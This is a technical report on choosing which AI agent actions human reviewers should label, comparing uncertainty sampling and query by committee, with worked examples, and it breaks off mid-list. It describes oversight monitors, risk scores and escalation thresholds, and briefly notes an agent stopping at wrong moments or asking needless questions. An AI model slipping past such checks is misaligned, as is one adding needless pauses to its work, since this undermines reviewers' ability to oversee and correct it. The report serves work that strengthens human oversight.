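# Uncertainty sampling and query by committee for choosing which agent actions people should label

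## Why people can check only some of an agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages, make payments or move a robot. Each of these steps is an action, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one task. People oversee agents partly by labelling their actions. A label is a reviewer's verdict on an action, such as "acceptable" or "wrong", or the action the reviewer would have taken instead. Agents act much faster than reviewers can read, so reviewers can check only some actions and need a way to select them. Two families of selection rule come from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learning algorithm chooses which items get labels. Uncertainty sampling picks the items on which one model's prediction is least certain. Query by committee picks the items on which the predictions of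 several models trained for the same task differ most.

Companies that use agents heavily already lack the human attention to check everything their agents do. By August 2026, interactive agents at the AI developer Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced. People cope by reading less closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, found that they skimmed and treated a sensible plan or a passed test as a sign that the code was correct. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks but only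 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before release cannot replace review, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent could take.

The running example in this report is a made-up company whose agents propose 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them wrong. Its reviewers can label 200 actions a day, which is the review budget. At two minutes each, that takes nearly seven hours, whereas labelling all 10,000 would occupy more than forty people full time. If the reviewers choose their 200 at random, they see 2% of the actions and find an average of two wrong ones a day. On roughly one day in eight they find none. A perfect selection rule would select all 100 wrong actions using half the budget, so a better rule could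 raise the daily average from two to at most 100. Real reviewers also tire and make mistakes, which these figures ignore.

### The active-learning loop

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the procedure as a cycle that starts with a small set of labelled items and a large supply of unlabelled ones. In the running example, the company trains a scoring model on the labelled actions to predict which label a reviewer would give. The scoring model then scores every unlabelled action, and a selection rule uses the scores to choose actions for review. Reviewers label those actions, the company adds the new labels to the training set and retrains the scoring model, and the cycle repeats.

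In pool-based selection, the company collects the unlabelled actions first, then uses the rule to rank them all and pick the best candidates. It could do this every evening, sending reviewers the top 200 of the day's 10,000 actions. In stream-based selection, the actions arrive one at a time, and the company must decide whether to send each one to a reviewer before it has seen the rest. The rule therefore needs a threshold set in advance, and if the threshold is too low, the day's 200 reviews may be used up by noon.

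Taking the top 200 actions from a pool can waste labels on repeats. If one agent has issued the same odd command 150 times, that command may fill most of the list, although a few labels would have been enough. Settles reports that picking the N highest-scoring items in one batch often works badly for this reason, and that batches built for variety do better.

### Why a few chosen labels can replace many random ones

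In the simplest case, the scoring model only has to find a single number. Suppose the agents issue refunds, and reviewers accept every refund up to some limit and reject every larger one. To find the limit, *n* refunds are sorted by size and a reviewer labels the middle one. The limit is in the upper half if the reviewer accepts that refund, and in the lower half otherwise. The reviewer then labels the middle refund of the remaining half, and so on. Each label halves the number of candidates, so about log₂(*n*) labels are enough, or 10 for a thousand refunds and 14 for ten thousand.

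Random labels do much worse, because most of them fall far from the limit and only confirm what earlier labels already imply. Fourteen random labels among 10,000 refunds typically leave about 1,300 refunds undecided between the largest known acceptable one and the smallest known wrong one. To find the limit exactly, people have to label the nearest refund on each side of it, which takes about 6,700 random labels on average.

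Settles states that, in general, the number of labels needed to reach a tolerable error rate ε grows like 1/ε with random labelling and like log(1/ε) with the halving search. *Activized Learning* (2011) states that log₂(*m*) + 1 chosen labels achieve the same error rate as *m* labelled examples, so 11 chosen labels are enough to match 1,024 labelled examples.

The gain is smaller in more realistic problems, but there is often still one. In one of Settles's demonstrations, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey reached 81% accuracy with 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling, compared with 73% with 30 chosen at random. Settles also cites cases where active learning needed more labels than random sampling, and suspects that journals are more likely to publish the successes.

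The refund search works because there is one boundary and everybody knows which side is which. Searching is harder when wrong actions are rare and occupy a narrow band with acceptable actions on either side, because a reviewer has no boundary to close in on until they find one wrong action. *Activized Learning* treats this as its second example, and its method uses half its labels to look for a first wrong action, then classifies everything as negative if it finds none. In the running example, where 1% of actions are wrong, a reviewer drawing at random needs about 100 labels on average to find the first wrong one. That uses half a day's labels before the reviewer can start narrowing down the band's edges.

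### Teaching the scoring model or stopping the action

A person's label can improve the scoring model's later scores, or it can stop the current action before it does harm. Active learning was developed mainly for the first purpose, in tasks such as sorting posts by topic, where leaving a post about baseball unlabelled does no harm.

In one of the day's 10,000 actions, an agent converts some files to a format that is absent from the scoring model's training data. The model puts the chance that the action is wrong at 50%, but a mistake would do little harm because the agent keeps the originals. In another, an agent is about to delete a customer database, and the model puts the chance that the action is wrong at 95%. Labeling the conversion would improve the model more, because its label is hard to predict and hundreds of similar conversions may follow. A person or an automatic block still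 has to catch the deletion, even though labeling it would barely improve the model, since the reviewer will very probably confirm the prediction.

The two jobs can also call for different choices when some mistakes are much worse than others. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, assigns a loss of 1 point to a needless interruption, 5 to letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 to letting through one that should never run. A 10% chance of the worst mistake then carries an expected loss of 5 points, while a 50% chance of the middle one carries only 2.5. The first action is therefore more urgent to check, even though its score is less uncertain. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio, and a low enough ratio would reverse the order.

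Even when the only goal is to train the model, the least certain item is not always the best one to label. Settles gives the example of an outlier that lies on the boundary between two classes. The model's prediction for it is maximally uncertain, but its label provides little information about ordinary items.

Practical guidance tends to mix two purposes of human review, stopping actions and learning from them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserving human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. The first three are reasons to stop an action, while novelty and low confidence are at least as much reasons to learn from it. The framework also advises leaving a share of decisions to people, partly because their choices supply training data.

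Sending every irreversible action to a reviewer is a simple rule that requires no learning, and it may work fairly well for stopping wrong actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though it relied on its own model to classify each call. At that rate, the running example has about 80 irreversible actions a day, so the company could review them all and still have 120 reviews left. The rule would miss any wrong action that only looks reversible, and the scoring model would learn very little about the other 9,920 actions.

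People can label training examples later, choosing them from a pool of past actions. But if a label is meant to stop an action, a person has to give it before the action runs. This usually means choosing from the stream of actions as the agent proposes them, and making the agent wait for the label.

People also label actions to measure how agents compare. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm chooses which tasks and agents to test next so that it can rank the agents with as few tests as possible. The best test for ranking agents may not be the one that improves a scoring model most or prevents the most harm.

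### Whose uncertainty the score measures

An agent's uncertainty about what to do is different from a scoring model's uncertainty about whether a reviewer would accept the agent's proposed action. One can be high while the other is low. When two names for a file are equally good, the agent has no clear preference, but the scoring model can be confident that a reviewer would accept either. An agent that has misread its instructions may delete the wrong folder without showing any uncertainty, and then only an outside check can catch the mistake.

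*Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around agents, distinguishes three ways to involve a person. An agent can ask for human input when it is uncertain or needs its task clarified. The orchestrator, a component that coordinates several agents, can call for review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost, even if no agent has asked. The designer can also set certain checkpoints in advance.

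According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent's doubt reflects real difficulty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while getting approval before an action accounted for 11%. Most of these pauses concern what the user wants or what information is missing. They are useful, but a company that used them to find its 100 wrong actions would depend on the agent to suspect its own mistakes.

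In Turan's system, components outside the agent judge its actions. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model gives the rest a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the others go to a person, which is called escalation. A high risk score differs from an uncertain one. A score of 95 indicates confidence that the action is dangerous, while uncertainty is greatest somewhere in the middle of the scale, however it is calculated.

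### What makes a score trustworthy

Scores can fail in two independent ways, and each has its own measure. One of these measures is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If the scoring model gives each of 500 actions a 10% chance of being wrong, about 50 should be wrong. To check this, evaluators sort the predictions into probability bands and compare the average prediction in each band with the share of actions that were wrong.

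AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a randomly drawn wrong action above a randomly drawn acceptable one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The running example has 100 wrong actions and 9,900 acceptable ones, which make 990,000 pairs, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the wrong action scores higher.

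A scoring model can be well calibrated but rank actions badly, or the reverse. If 1% of actions are wrong and the model gives every action a 1% chance of being wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless for choosing which actions to review. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model makes the probabilities too low but leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. Only the ranking matters when reviewers take the top 200 actions from a pool, but weighing an action's expected harm against the cost of a review requires accurate probabilities.

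A high AUROC can also be misleading when wrong actions are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are wrong, and 990 acceptable actions score above all of them while the other 8,910 score below. The AUROC is 0.9, but reviewers who check the 200 highest-scoring actions find no wrong ones. In a less extreme case, where the scores of wrong and acceptable actions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 puts about 37 of the 100 wrong actions in the top 200, compared with about two in a random 200.

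More labels can reduce only some of the uncertainty in a score. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from ignorance epistemic. Settles describes a region of uncertainty made up of the items on which two models can disagree even though both fit every label collected so far. New labels shrink that region, just as each answer about a refund narrows the search for the limit. Other uncertainty, called aleatoric, lies in the item itself. Reviewers would disagree about such an action however many similar ones they had labelled.

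Turan's experiment suggests that the second kind may be common among borderline actions. Three language models, playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about rules, labelled the same 125 actions by coding agents. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Because the reviewers were simulated and Turan had weighted the set towards hard cases, the kappa is at best a rough guide to how much human reviewers would differ over an ordinary day's actions.

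Labels on such actions are mostly wasted as training data, and a rule that selects the actions with the least certain scores can keep requesting them indefinitely. Having a person review these actions may still be worthwhile when the aim is to decide whether to stop them. For example, whether to rewrite the shared history of a code project can depend on how much risk the team will accept, in which case the reviewer has to make a decision that no number of earlier labels could have settled.

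## Uncertainty sampling: asking about the actions a model is least sure of

Uncertainty sampling needs only one scoring model, so it is usually the easiest selection rule to set up. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes it as the most commonly used rule in active learning because it is simple and efficient. Lewis and Gale (1994) named the method in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. Their active-learning loop starts with an initial classifier, a model that sorts items into classes. In each round, a person labels the *b* items whose class the current classifier is least certain of, and the loop runs until the person stops labelling.

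Ideally *b* is 1, so that every label can influence the next choice, but larger batches save computing time. In the running example, where reviewers get one list a day, *b* is 200.

When the only labels are "acceptable" and "wrong", the least certain action is the one whose predicted chance of being wrong is closest to 50%. Lewis and Gale compared uncertainty sampling with relevance sampling, in which people label the items most likely to belong to the class they are looking for. An action with a 95% predicted chance of being wrong would come near the top under relevance sampling but would not be selected under uncertainty sampling. Lewis and Gale thought relevance sampling was reasonable for someone who mainly wants to see the relevant items, but a poor way to train a classifier. A company therefore has reason to prefer relevance sampling if it wants to stop wrong actions today, and uncertainty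 sampling if it wants a better scoring model next month.

The two rules can also produce the same list. If wrong actions are so rare that no score exceeds 50%, the actions closest to 50% are those with the highest scores. Poor calibration can have the same effect. If every score is half the true probability, an action with a 50% chance of being wrong scores 25%, and one with a 90% chance scores 45%. Uncertainty sampling then picks the second action first, although its label is much easier to predict. Unlike relevance sampling, which needs only a good ranking, uncertainty sampling also needs the scores near 50% to be about right.

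### The newswire experiment

Lewis and Gale tested their procedure on 371,454 titles of Associated Press news items from 1988 to early 1993. They defined ten categories, such as box-office reports and hostages, and trained a yes-or-no classifier for each. The categories each covered between 0.07% and 0.49% of the training titles, so all ten were rarer than wrong actions are in the running example.

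Each run began with three titles from the category and added four labelled titles in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999. The researchers did ten runs per category. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the same three titles plus random samples of up to the whole training set of 319,463 titles. They measured success by F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of titles assigned to the category that belong there and recall *R* is the share of the category's titles that the classifier finds.

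In most cases, fewer than 1,000 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling did as well as 100,000 or more chosen at random. The often-quoted 500-fold saving comes from some cases where random sampling needed 500 times as many labels. Uncertainty sampling also beat relevance sampling in every category. For box-office reports, the average F1 was 0.70 with 999 titles chosen by uncertainty and 0.48 with 999 chosen by relevance. No method worked for the rarest category, where even the full training set gave an F1 of only 0.05.

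The reduction in labels is so large mainly because random sampling finds so few members of rare categories. A random thousand titles contained, on average, between 0.7 and 4.9 members, depending on the category, so the classifier had almost nothing to learn from beyond its three starting examples. The label counts also leave out the work of finding those three examples, which by random labelling would have taken about 600 labels for the most common category and 4,600 for the rarest. Lewis and Gale suggest that a person could instead supply a few words typical of the category to create the first classifier. A company could similarly start with a few known wrong actions from past incidents.

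The comparison had another weakness. In six of the ten categories, the classifier trained on 999 chosen titles beat the one trained on all 319,463, even though the larger set included those 999. Lewis and Gale concluded that their training method made poor use of large samples, probably because it kept too many words as features. Part of the 500-fold figure therefore comes from a method that put random sampling at a disadvantage. The experiment is also dated, because its classifier learned from word counts in the labelled titles, whereas a scoring model today can start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text and code.

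### Least confidence, margin and entropy

Settles gives three common ways to measure how uncertain a prediction is when there are more than two labels. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the most likely label, *p*₂ that of the second most likely, and so on.

- **Least confidence** is 1 − *p*₁, the model's estimate of the chance that its preferred label is wrong. The rule selects the action with the highest value.
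- **Margin** is *p*₁ − *p*₂, the gap between the two leading labels. The rule selects the action with the smallest gap.
- **Entropy** is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, summed over all the labels and measured in bits. It is 0 when one label is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely, which for three labels gives 1.58 bits. The rule selects the action with the highest value.

Suppose reviewers in the running example can allow an action, block it, or tell the agent to ask the user first. The scoring model gives these probabilities for three actions:

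| Action | Allow | Block | Ask the user | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old log files | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | **0.02** | 1.12 |
| Install an unfamiliar package | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | **0.55** | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| Email a supplier | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.22 | **1.52** |

Each score ranks a different action first, shown in bold. Least confidence selects the installation because its most likely label has a lower probability than any other action's most likely label. Margin selects the deletion because its two most likely labels are almost tied, and it ignores the third label's near-zero probability. Entropy uses all three labels and selects the email, whose probabilities are the most evenly spread.

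The three scores always produce the same ranking when there are only two labels. If the company merges "block" and "ask the user" into "do not run yet", the chances of "allow" are 0.50 for the deletion, 0.48 for the email and 0.15 for the installation. All three scores rank the deletion first, the email second and the installation last, because each depends only on how far the probability is from 50%. If one label has probability *p*, least confidence equals ½ − |*p* − ½|, margin equals 2|*p* − ½|, and entropy falls steadily as |*p* − ½| grows.

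Settles reports that comparisons of the three scores have given mixed results. Margin and least confidence seem better suited to reducing the number of wrong predictions, and entropy to improving the predicted probabilities as a whole. None of the three depends on which labels the model is confusing. Most of the doubt about the installation is over whether to block it or ask the user, and the agent has to wait either way. The doubt about the deletion is over whether the files disappear. Merging labels that lead to the same immediate outcome may therefore matter more than the choice of score.

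The same idea applies to an agent's own choices. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), an agent has two possible actions in each state and estimates the long-run reward of each. After every episode, a person labels the states in which the two estimates are closest. The margin between the estimates measures how undecided the agent is, which may differ from uncertainty about what a reviewer would say. The margin also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a gap of 0.1 can be large in one task and negligible in another.

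### Noisy labels and repeated actions

Some error remains however many labels the model gets. Settles shows where it comes from by splitting a model's expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is aleatoric uncertainty, such as disagreement between reviewers. Bias is error that comes from the type of model, for example when the model can draw only straight boundaries but the true boundary is curved. Variance is error that comes from learning from one limited set of labels. More labels reduce variance but not noise or bias.

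None of the three uncertainty scores can separate these parts. An action that splits reviewers evenly and an action unlike anything labelled so far can both score 50%, which gives each an entropy of 1 bit. After twenty labels, the score for the unfamiliar kind will probably move towards 0 or 100%, while the score for the disputed kind will still be near 50%. The company could stop collecting training labels on kinds of action whose scores stay near 50% after labelling.

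To limit the labels wasted on repeated actions, Lewis and Gale took half of each batch from just above 50% and half from just below. Identical actions get identical scores, so copies all fall on the same side and can fill at most half the batch. Under this rule, the odd command that one agent issued 150 times could still take 100 of the company's 200 places, which is far too many. The rule also doesn't limit near-copies whose scores differ slightly and fall on both sides of 50%.

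The anomaly-detection system reduces repeated labelling by copying each human label to similar unlabelled items and keeping the copied labels with the highest confidence. One label for the odd command could then cover all 150 cases, but a reviewer's mistake would spread to them too.

### A first model that looks in the wrong place

The scoring model's own scores determine which examples it is trained on next, so a bad starting set can affect every later round. Lewis and Gale found that uncertainty sampling took considerably longer to start finding more members of a category when the three starting titles were badly unrepresentative of it.

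Sometimes the model never recovers. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, gives an example that can be restated with refunds. Sorted by size, the refunds fall into four groups:

- The smallest 45% are all acceptable.
- The next 5% are all wrong.
- In the next 5%, the smaller half are acceptable and the larger half are wrong.
- The largest 45% are all wrong.

The scoring model can learn only a single limit, accepting every refund below it and rejecting every refund above it. A small random sample will probably come entirely from the two large groups, so the model's first limit falls between them, in the mixed group. The least certain refunds are those next to the limit, so reviewers label refunds from the mixed group in every later round. The final limit misjudges 5% of refunds, all of them in the overlooked group of wrong refunds. A limit just below that group would misjudge only 2.5%.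 Further rounds don't correct the mistake, because the model has high confidence in its decisions about the overlooked group and uncertainty sampling never selects refunds from it.

A larger random sample at the start makes this less likely. Ten random refunds miss a group that makes up 5% of refunds about 60% of the time, and sixty miss it about 5% of the time. But some kinds of wrong action are much rarer. If one kind accounts for 10 of the day's 10,000 actions, it takes about 3,000 random labels to have a 95% chance of seeing one example, which is fifteen days of the review budget. This is one reason to keep some random checks running permanently. Dasgupta also describes methods that keep track of every limit still compatible with the labels, instead of only the best one. Those limits classify the overlooked group differently, so the methods select actions from it for labeling. Query by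 committee is based on the same idea.

### Items that no model can learn

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested active learning on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They tried eight selection methods, including least confidence, entropy, and rules that use disagreement or variety, with five models and four datasets. Overall, none did better than random selection, and some did worse. The results held when the researchers varied the size of the starting set and when they simplified the task to 20 possible answers.

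To find out why, they trained a model on all the data and recorded the probability it gave to each question's correct answer throughout training. For 25 to 30% of the questions, that probability started low and stayed low. These questions were usually labelled correctly, but many required the model to read text in the picture or to know something the picture did not show, such as what a symbol on a car's bonnet stands for. Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups collective outliers, because they differ from the rest of the data but resemble one another.

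Uncertainty sampling selected many of the hard-to-learn questions early, since a model that cannot answer a question also tends to be uncertain about it. Random selection took them only in proportion to their share of the pool, so more of its early labels went to questions the model could learn. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the hardest-to-learn half of the pool, the active methods became up to two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less.

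The models in this experiment are old, and current ones are much better at reading text in pictures. But a scoring model for agent actions could have the same problem whenever the verdict depends on something outside its input. For instance, a manager may have approved a large refund by phone, leaving no trace in the agent's records. The scoring model can't distinguish acceptable refunds like this from wrong ones, so it remains uncertain about both however many labels it gets. Those labels add little as training data until the company adds phone approvals to the records.

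The diagnosis is also hard to use before labelling, because Karamcheti and colleagues needed the correct answer to every question to find the outliers. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026) tries to avoid this problem when choosing examples for training language models to follow instructions. It estimates how useful an unlabelled example would be in training from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes while reading the example. The paper argues that neither uncertainty nor variety reliably predicts whether an example will improve a language model.

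### Labels that help one model and hurt the next

*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) examines how reliably active learning beats random selection, and what happens when a team later uses the labels to train a different model. Its text classification experiments covered four datasets, three types of classifier and three selection rules, including uncertainty sampling by entropy. Active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of the reported cases. At least one rule beat random selection in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, but the best rule varied, and a team has to choose one before seeing the results.

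When one model chose the items and another learned from them, the success rate fell to 37.5%. On film reviews, for example, one neural network reached 67.2% accuracy when trained on randomly chosen reviews, but only 65.1% when a simpler classifier chose the same number. An item near one model's decision boundary may be far from another's, so the second model gets an unusual sample with no compensating benefit. Active learning did consistently help with marking names in text, even when the two models differed.

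These models, too, are now old, but companies probably replace their models more often than they did in 2018. If the company in the running example changes its scoring model every few months, it will keep training new models on labels that earlier ones chose. Lowell and colleagues also point out that a team cannot tell whether active learning is working without a fairly large random sample to compare it with, and labelling that sample takes up some of the effort that active learning saves. The same sample would also help measure the error rate, since the actions a model is least sure of are not representative of all actions.

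### Adding variety to the selection

Many newer methods combine an action's usefulness with its difference from the actions already chosen. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, do this by multiplication. Their method first selects the item with the highest usefulness score. It then repeatedly selects the item with the highest value of

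usefulness × distance to the nearest item already chosen.

Wu and colleagues built the method to choose maths and medical questions for training language models. Their usefulness score is the change in a model's hidden states between the start and end of its reasoning. A company could use entropy instead and multiply it by distance. An action with an entropy of 0.9 at a distance of 0.1 from a chosen action then scores 0.09, and ranks below one with an entropy of 0.6 at a distance of 0.5, which scores 0.30. Once one copy of the odd command is on the list, the other 149 have a distance of zero and so score zero. In their tests, the combination did better than methods that used only variety or only difficulty and uncertainty.

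Variety also keeps the labels from all going to the hardest kind of work. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) criticises an earlier method because it always chooses the tasks with the highest uncertainty, so it would use all its labels on the most difficult tasks and neglect the rest. In the running example, database migrations might fill the list every day, and nobody would look at customer emails.

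Choosing varied items does not solve the problem of unlearnable items and can make it worse, because outliers are by definition far from most other items. Karamcheti and colleagues found that a method built purely for variety also kept selecting the unlearnable questions. Variety also helps little when the first model has overlooked a whole group of actions. An action from that group gets a high distance score but a usefulness score near zero, so the product of the two may still be too low to put it on the list.

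### Recent tests on language models and agent records

Uncertainty sampling may help less when the model already knows a lot. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in preference training, where a language model learns from labels saying which of two responses is better. Using entropy to choose prompts gave no consistent improvement over choosing them at random, though each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The paper suggests that a pretrained model needs only slight steering, for which almost any varied sample is enough.

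Active selection did help one model, Gemma-2B, when Oh and colleagues trained it to avoid harmful responses. Random selection sometimes caused the model's general abilities to collapse, with an average loss of about 10 points on standard benchmarks, while active selection kept them almost unchanged. The selection rule first chose uncertain prompts but then picked the response pairs with the clearest winner, measured by the gap in estimated quality, so the experiment doesn't test uncertainty sampling alone. All the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and other AI models supplied the labels.

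Two other experiments from 2026 come closer to reviewing agents. In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,918 trajectories, which they call traces, by inserting faults into recorded demonstrations of household tasks. For example, an object moves without warning, or a new rule forbids the agent to open the fridge. A classifier had to identify which part of the system the fault affected, who or what was responsible, and what caused it. The researchers scored the classifier by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

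Selection by entropy reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 with 300 labelled traces, 25% fewer than the 400 that random selection needed. This advantage disappeared as both methods levelled off near 0.66. The traces are synthetic, and the program that inserted the faults also supplied the labels, so the experiment did not include the mixed, gradual failures or mistaken labels found in real use.

The makeup of the pool used by Zuniga and colleagues helps explain the contrast with the 500-fold saving in the newswire experiment. Every trace in their pool contained a fault, and the five main types each made up between 17% and 21% of the total, so a random sample included plenty of examples of each. Their experiment tested how well entropy helps to sort faults that somebody has already found, whereas the company in the running example first has to find 100 wrong actions among 10,000.

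In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained detectors to spot when a robot begins to fail. The robots were simulated and ran on models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. At each time step, before the robot moves, the detector reads the internal state of the robot's model and estimates the probability of failure. A person has to go through the recording frame by frame to mark when a failure starts, so labeling whole trajectories is more practical than labeling isolated steps. The method calculates the entropy of the detector's prediction at every step, averages it over the trajectory, and sends the trajectories with the highest averages to a person.

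Reviewers labelled only 15% of the trajectories, on top of automatic training signals such as jerky or frozen movement. Ma and colleagues do not report how many random labels would have given the same accuracy, so their saving cannot be stated in the same way as the 300 against 400 traces. They do compare the two methods at the same 15% budget. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failing time steps in tasks that were absent from the training data, using the simpler of their two detectors:

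| Robot model | Share of its trajectories that succeed | Random selection | Selection by average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 81.4% | 0.783 | 0.905 |
| π0-FAST | 61.4% | 0.733 | 0.858 |
| OpenVLA | 53.8% | 0.639 | 0.630 |

Selecting by entropy helped a great deal with two of the robot models but not with OpenVLA, although the other detector improved slightly there, from 0.642 to 0.665. OpenVLA also failed most often, so a random sample of its trajectories already contained many failures. This fits the pattern in the newswire and household experiments, where careful selection helped most when the interesting cases were rare. Three robot models are too few to establish the pattern, and OpenVLA differs in other ways. For example, it plans only one movement at a time, which makes one of the automatic training signals less informative.

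Averaging entropy over a trajectory can hide a single highly uncertain step. Suppose a trajectory has 100 steps, with a failure probability of 50% at one step and 0.2% at each of the others. Its average entropy is 0.03 bits. A trajectory with a 5% failure probability at every step averages 0.29 bits and ranks far higher, although the detector isn't highly uncertain at any step. The second trajectory may well be better for training, since it has 100 mildly uncertain steps to learn from. But if the aim is to stop a dangerous movement, the company should rank trajectories by their highest-scoring step, or check each step as it comes.

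## Query by committee: asking where several models disagree

Uncertainty sampling misses any action that its one scoring model labels incorrectly with high confidence. Query by committee can still select that action if another model that fits the same labeled data predicts a different label.

In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) note that each new label rules out some of the models that fitted all the earlier ones. The best item to label splits the remaining models in half, because either answer then removes half of them. There are usually far too many models to calculate this split, so Seung and colleagues draw an even number at random from those that remain and look for an item that half of this committee classifies as positive and half as negative. The committee's vote is an estimate, from a small sample, of how all the remaining models would split.

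### The high-low game

In the simplest example in the 1992 paper, a player guesses a hidden number between 0 and 1 and learns after each guess whether it was too high or too low. The search for the refund limit works the same way. Any limit between the largest accepted refund and the smallest rejected one fits all the labels, and a label's information gain is the logarithm of the factor by which it shrinks this interval. Halving the interval gains 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

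Suppose the interval contains a share *V* of all refunds. A refund chosen at random falls outside the interval with probability 1 − *V*, in which case its label adds no information. If it falls inside, it splits the interval at a random point, and its label provides half a nat of information on average. The expected gain from a random label is therefore *V*/2 nats, which shrinks towards zero as the search narrows the interval. Once the interval contains 1% of refunds, a random label gains only 0.005 nats on average, or about 0.007 bits.

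Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, analysed a committee of two. For each item that arrives, their algorithm draws two new models from those that fit the labels, and requests a label only if the two disagree. In the refund search, the two models are two limits drawn at random from the interval. Let *t* be a refund's relative position in the interval, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The two limits disagree about the refund if one lies below it and the other above, which has probability 2*t*(1 − *t*). Averaged over the interval, this is 1/3, so the refunds that reach a reviewer have the density 6*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest in the middle. A label at position *t* has an expected gain of *H*(*t*) = −*t* ln *t* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *t*), and the average gain is

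∫₀¹ 6*t*(1 − *t*) *H*(*t*) d*t* = 7/12 nat ≈ 0.84 bits.

Two random limits thus achieve 84% of the gain from exact halving, however narrow the interval becomes. Narrowing the interval 10,000-fold takes about 16 labels on average, compared with 14 for halving.

The committee does have to score many more refunds to find one worth labelling. Only a third of the refunds inside the interval cause a disagreement, so about one refund in 300 goes to a reviewer when the interval contains 1% of refunds, and about one in 3,000 when it contains 0.1%. Scoring a refund costs far less than labelling it, but a company that chooses from a live stream may wait a long time for the next useful case.

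Larger committees come closer to gaining 1 bit of information per label, because an item that splits many members evenly is probably near the middle. Seung and colleagues found the same long-run pattern for perceptrons, which classify by comparing a weighted sum of their inputs with zero. The error eventually fell exponentially with the number of labels when a committee chose the items, but only in inverse proportion when they were chosen at random. When there were few labels relative to the number of weights, a committee of two did hardly better than random selection.

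### What the exponential guarantee requires

Freund and colleagues proved that this fast improvement extends beyond the refund game. Their theorem applies when every label that the committee requests has an expected gain of at least *g* bits. It also requires the class of models to have a finite VC dimension *d*, which is the largest number of items that models in the class can label in every possible combination. For a single refund limit, *d* is 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then reaches an error below ε using fewer than

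*n*₀ = (10(*d* + 1)/*g*) ln(4*m*₀/δ)

labels, where *m*₀ limits the number of unlabelled items it examines and grows slightly faster than 1/ε. Because *m*₀ appears inside a logarithm, the number of labels grows only like log(1/ε).

The guarantee is loose in absolute terms. For the refund limit, its upper bound is about 490 labels to reach an error of 1% with 95% confidence, while halving needs about 7. But reducing the error to 0.1% raises the upper bound only to about 550.

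The proof compares the total information in all the labels with the total in those the committee requests. Labels on random items provide less and less new information, so the first total grows only like the logarithm of the number of items. Each requested label adds at least *g* bits on average. The requested labels are a subset of all the labels, so the second total cannot exceed the first, and requests must become rarer. Rare requests mean that two random members rarely disagree. In this theory the true rule is a random draw from the models that fit, so the chance that two members disagree equals the chance that a random member is wrong.

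This lets the algorithm stop after a long enough run of items without a disagreement. After 200 labels, that run has to be about 1,480 items long for an error of 1% with the same 95% confidence.

High information gain does not by itself guarantee low error. Freund and colleagues give an example with two separate thresholds, which could be refund limits in euros and in dollars. A rule that always halves the range of possible euro limits gains a full bit from every label, yet never improves its decisions about dollars. The committee avoids this because it chooses from refunds as they arrive. Once its members nearly agree on the euro limit, most of their remaining disagreements concern dollars.

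The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

- **The labels contain no mistakes.** If a reviewer wrongly accepts one refund above the limit, the true limit no longer fits the labels and the search can never return to it.
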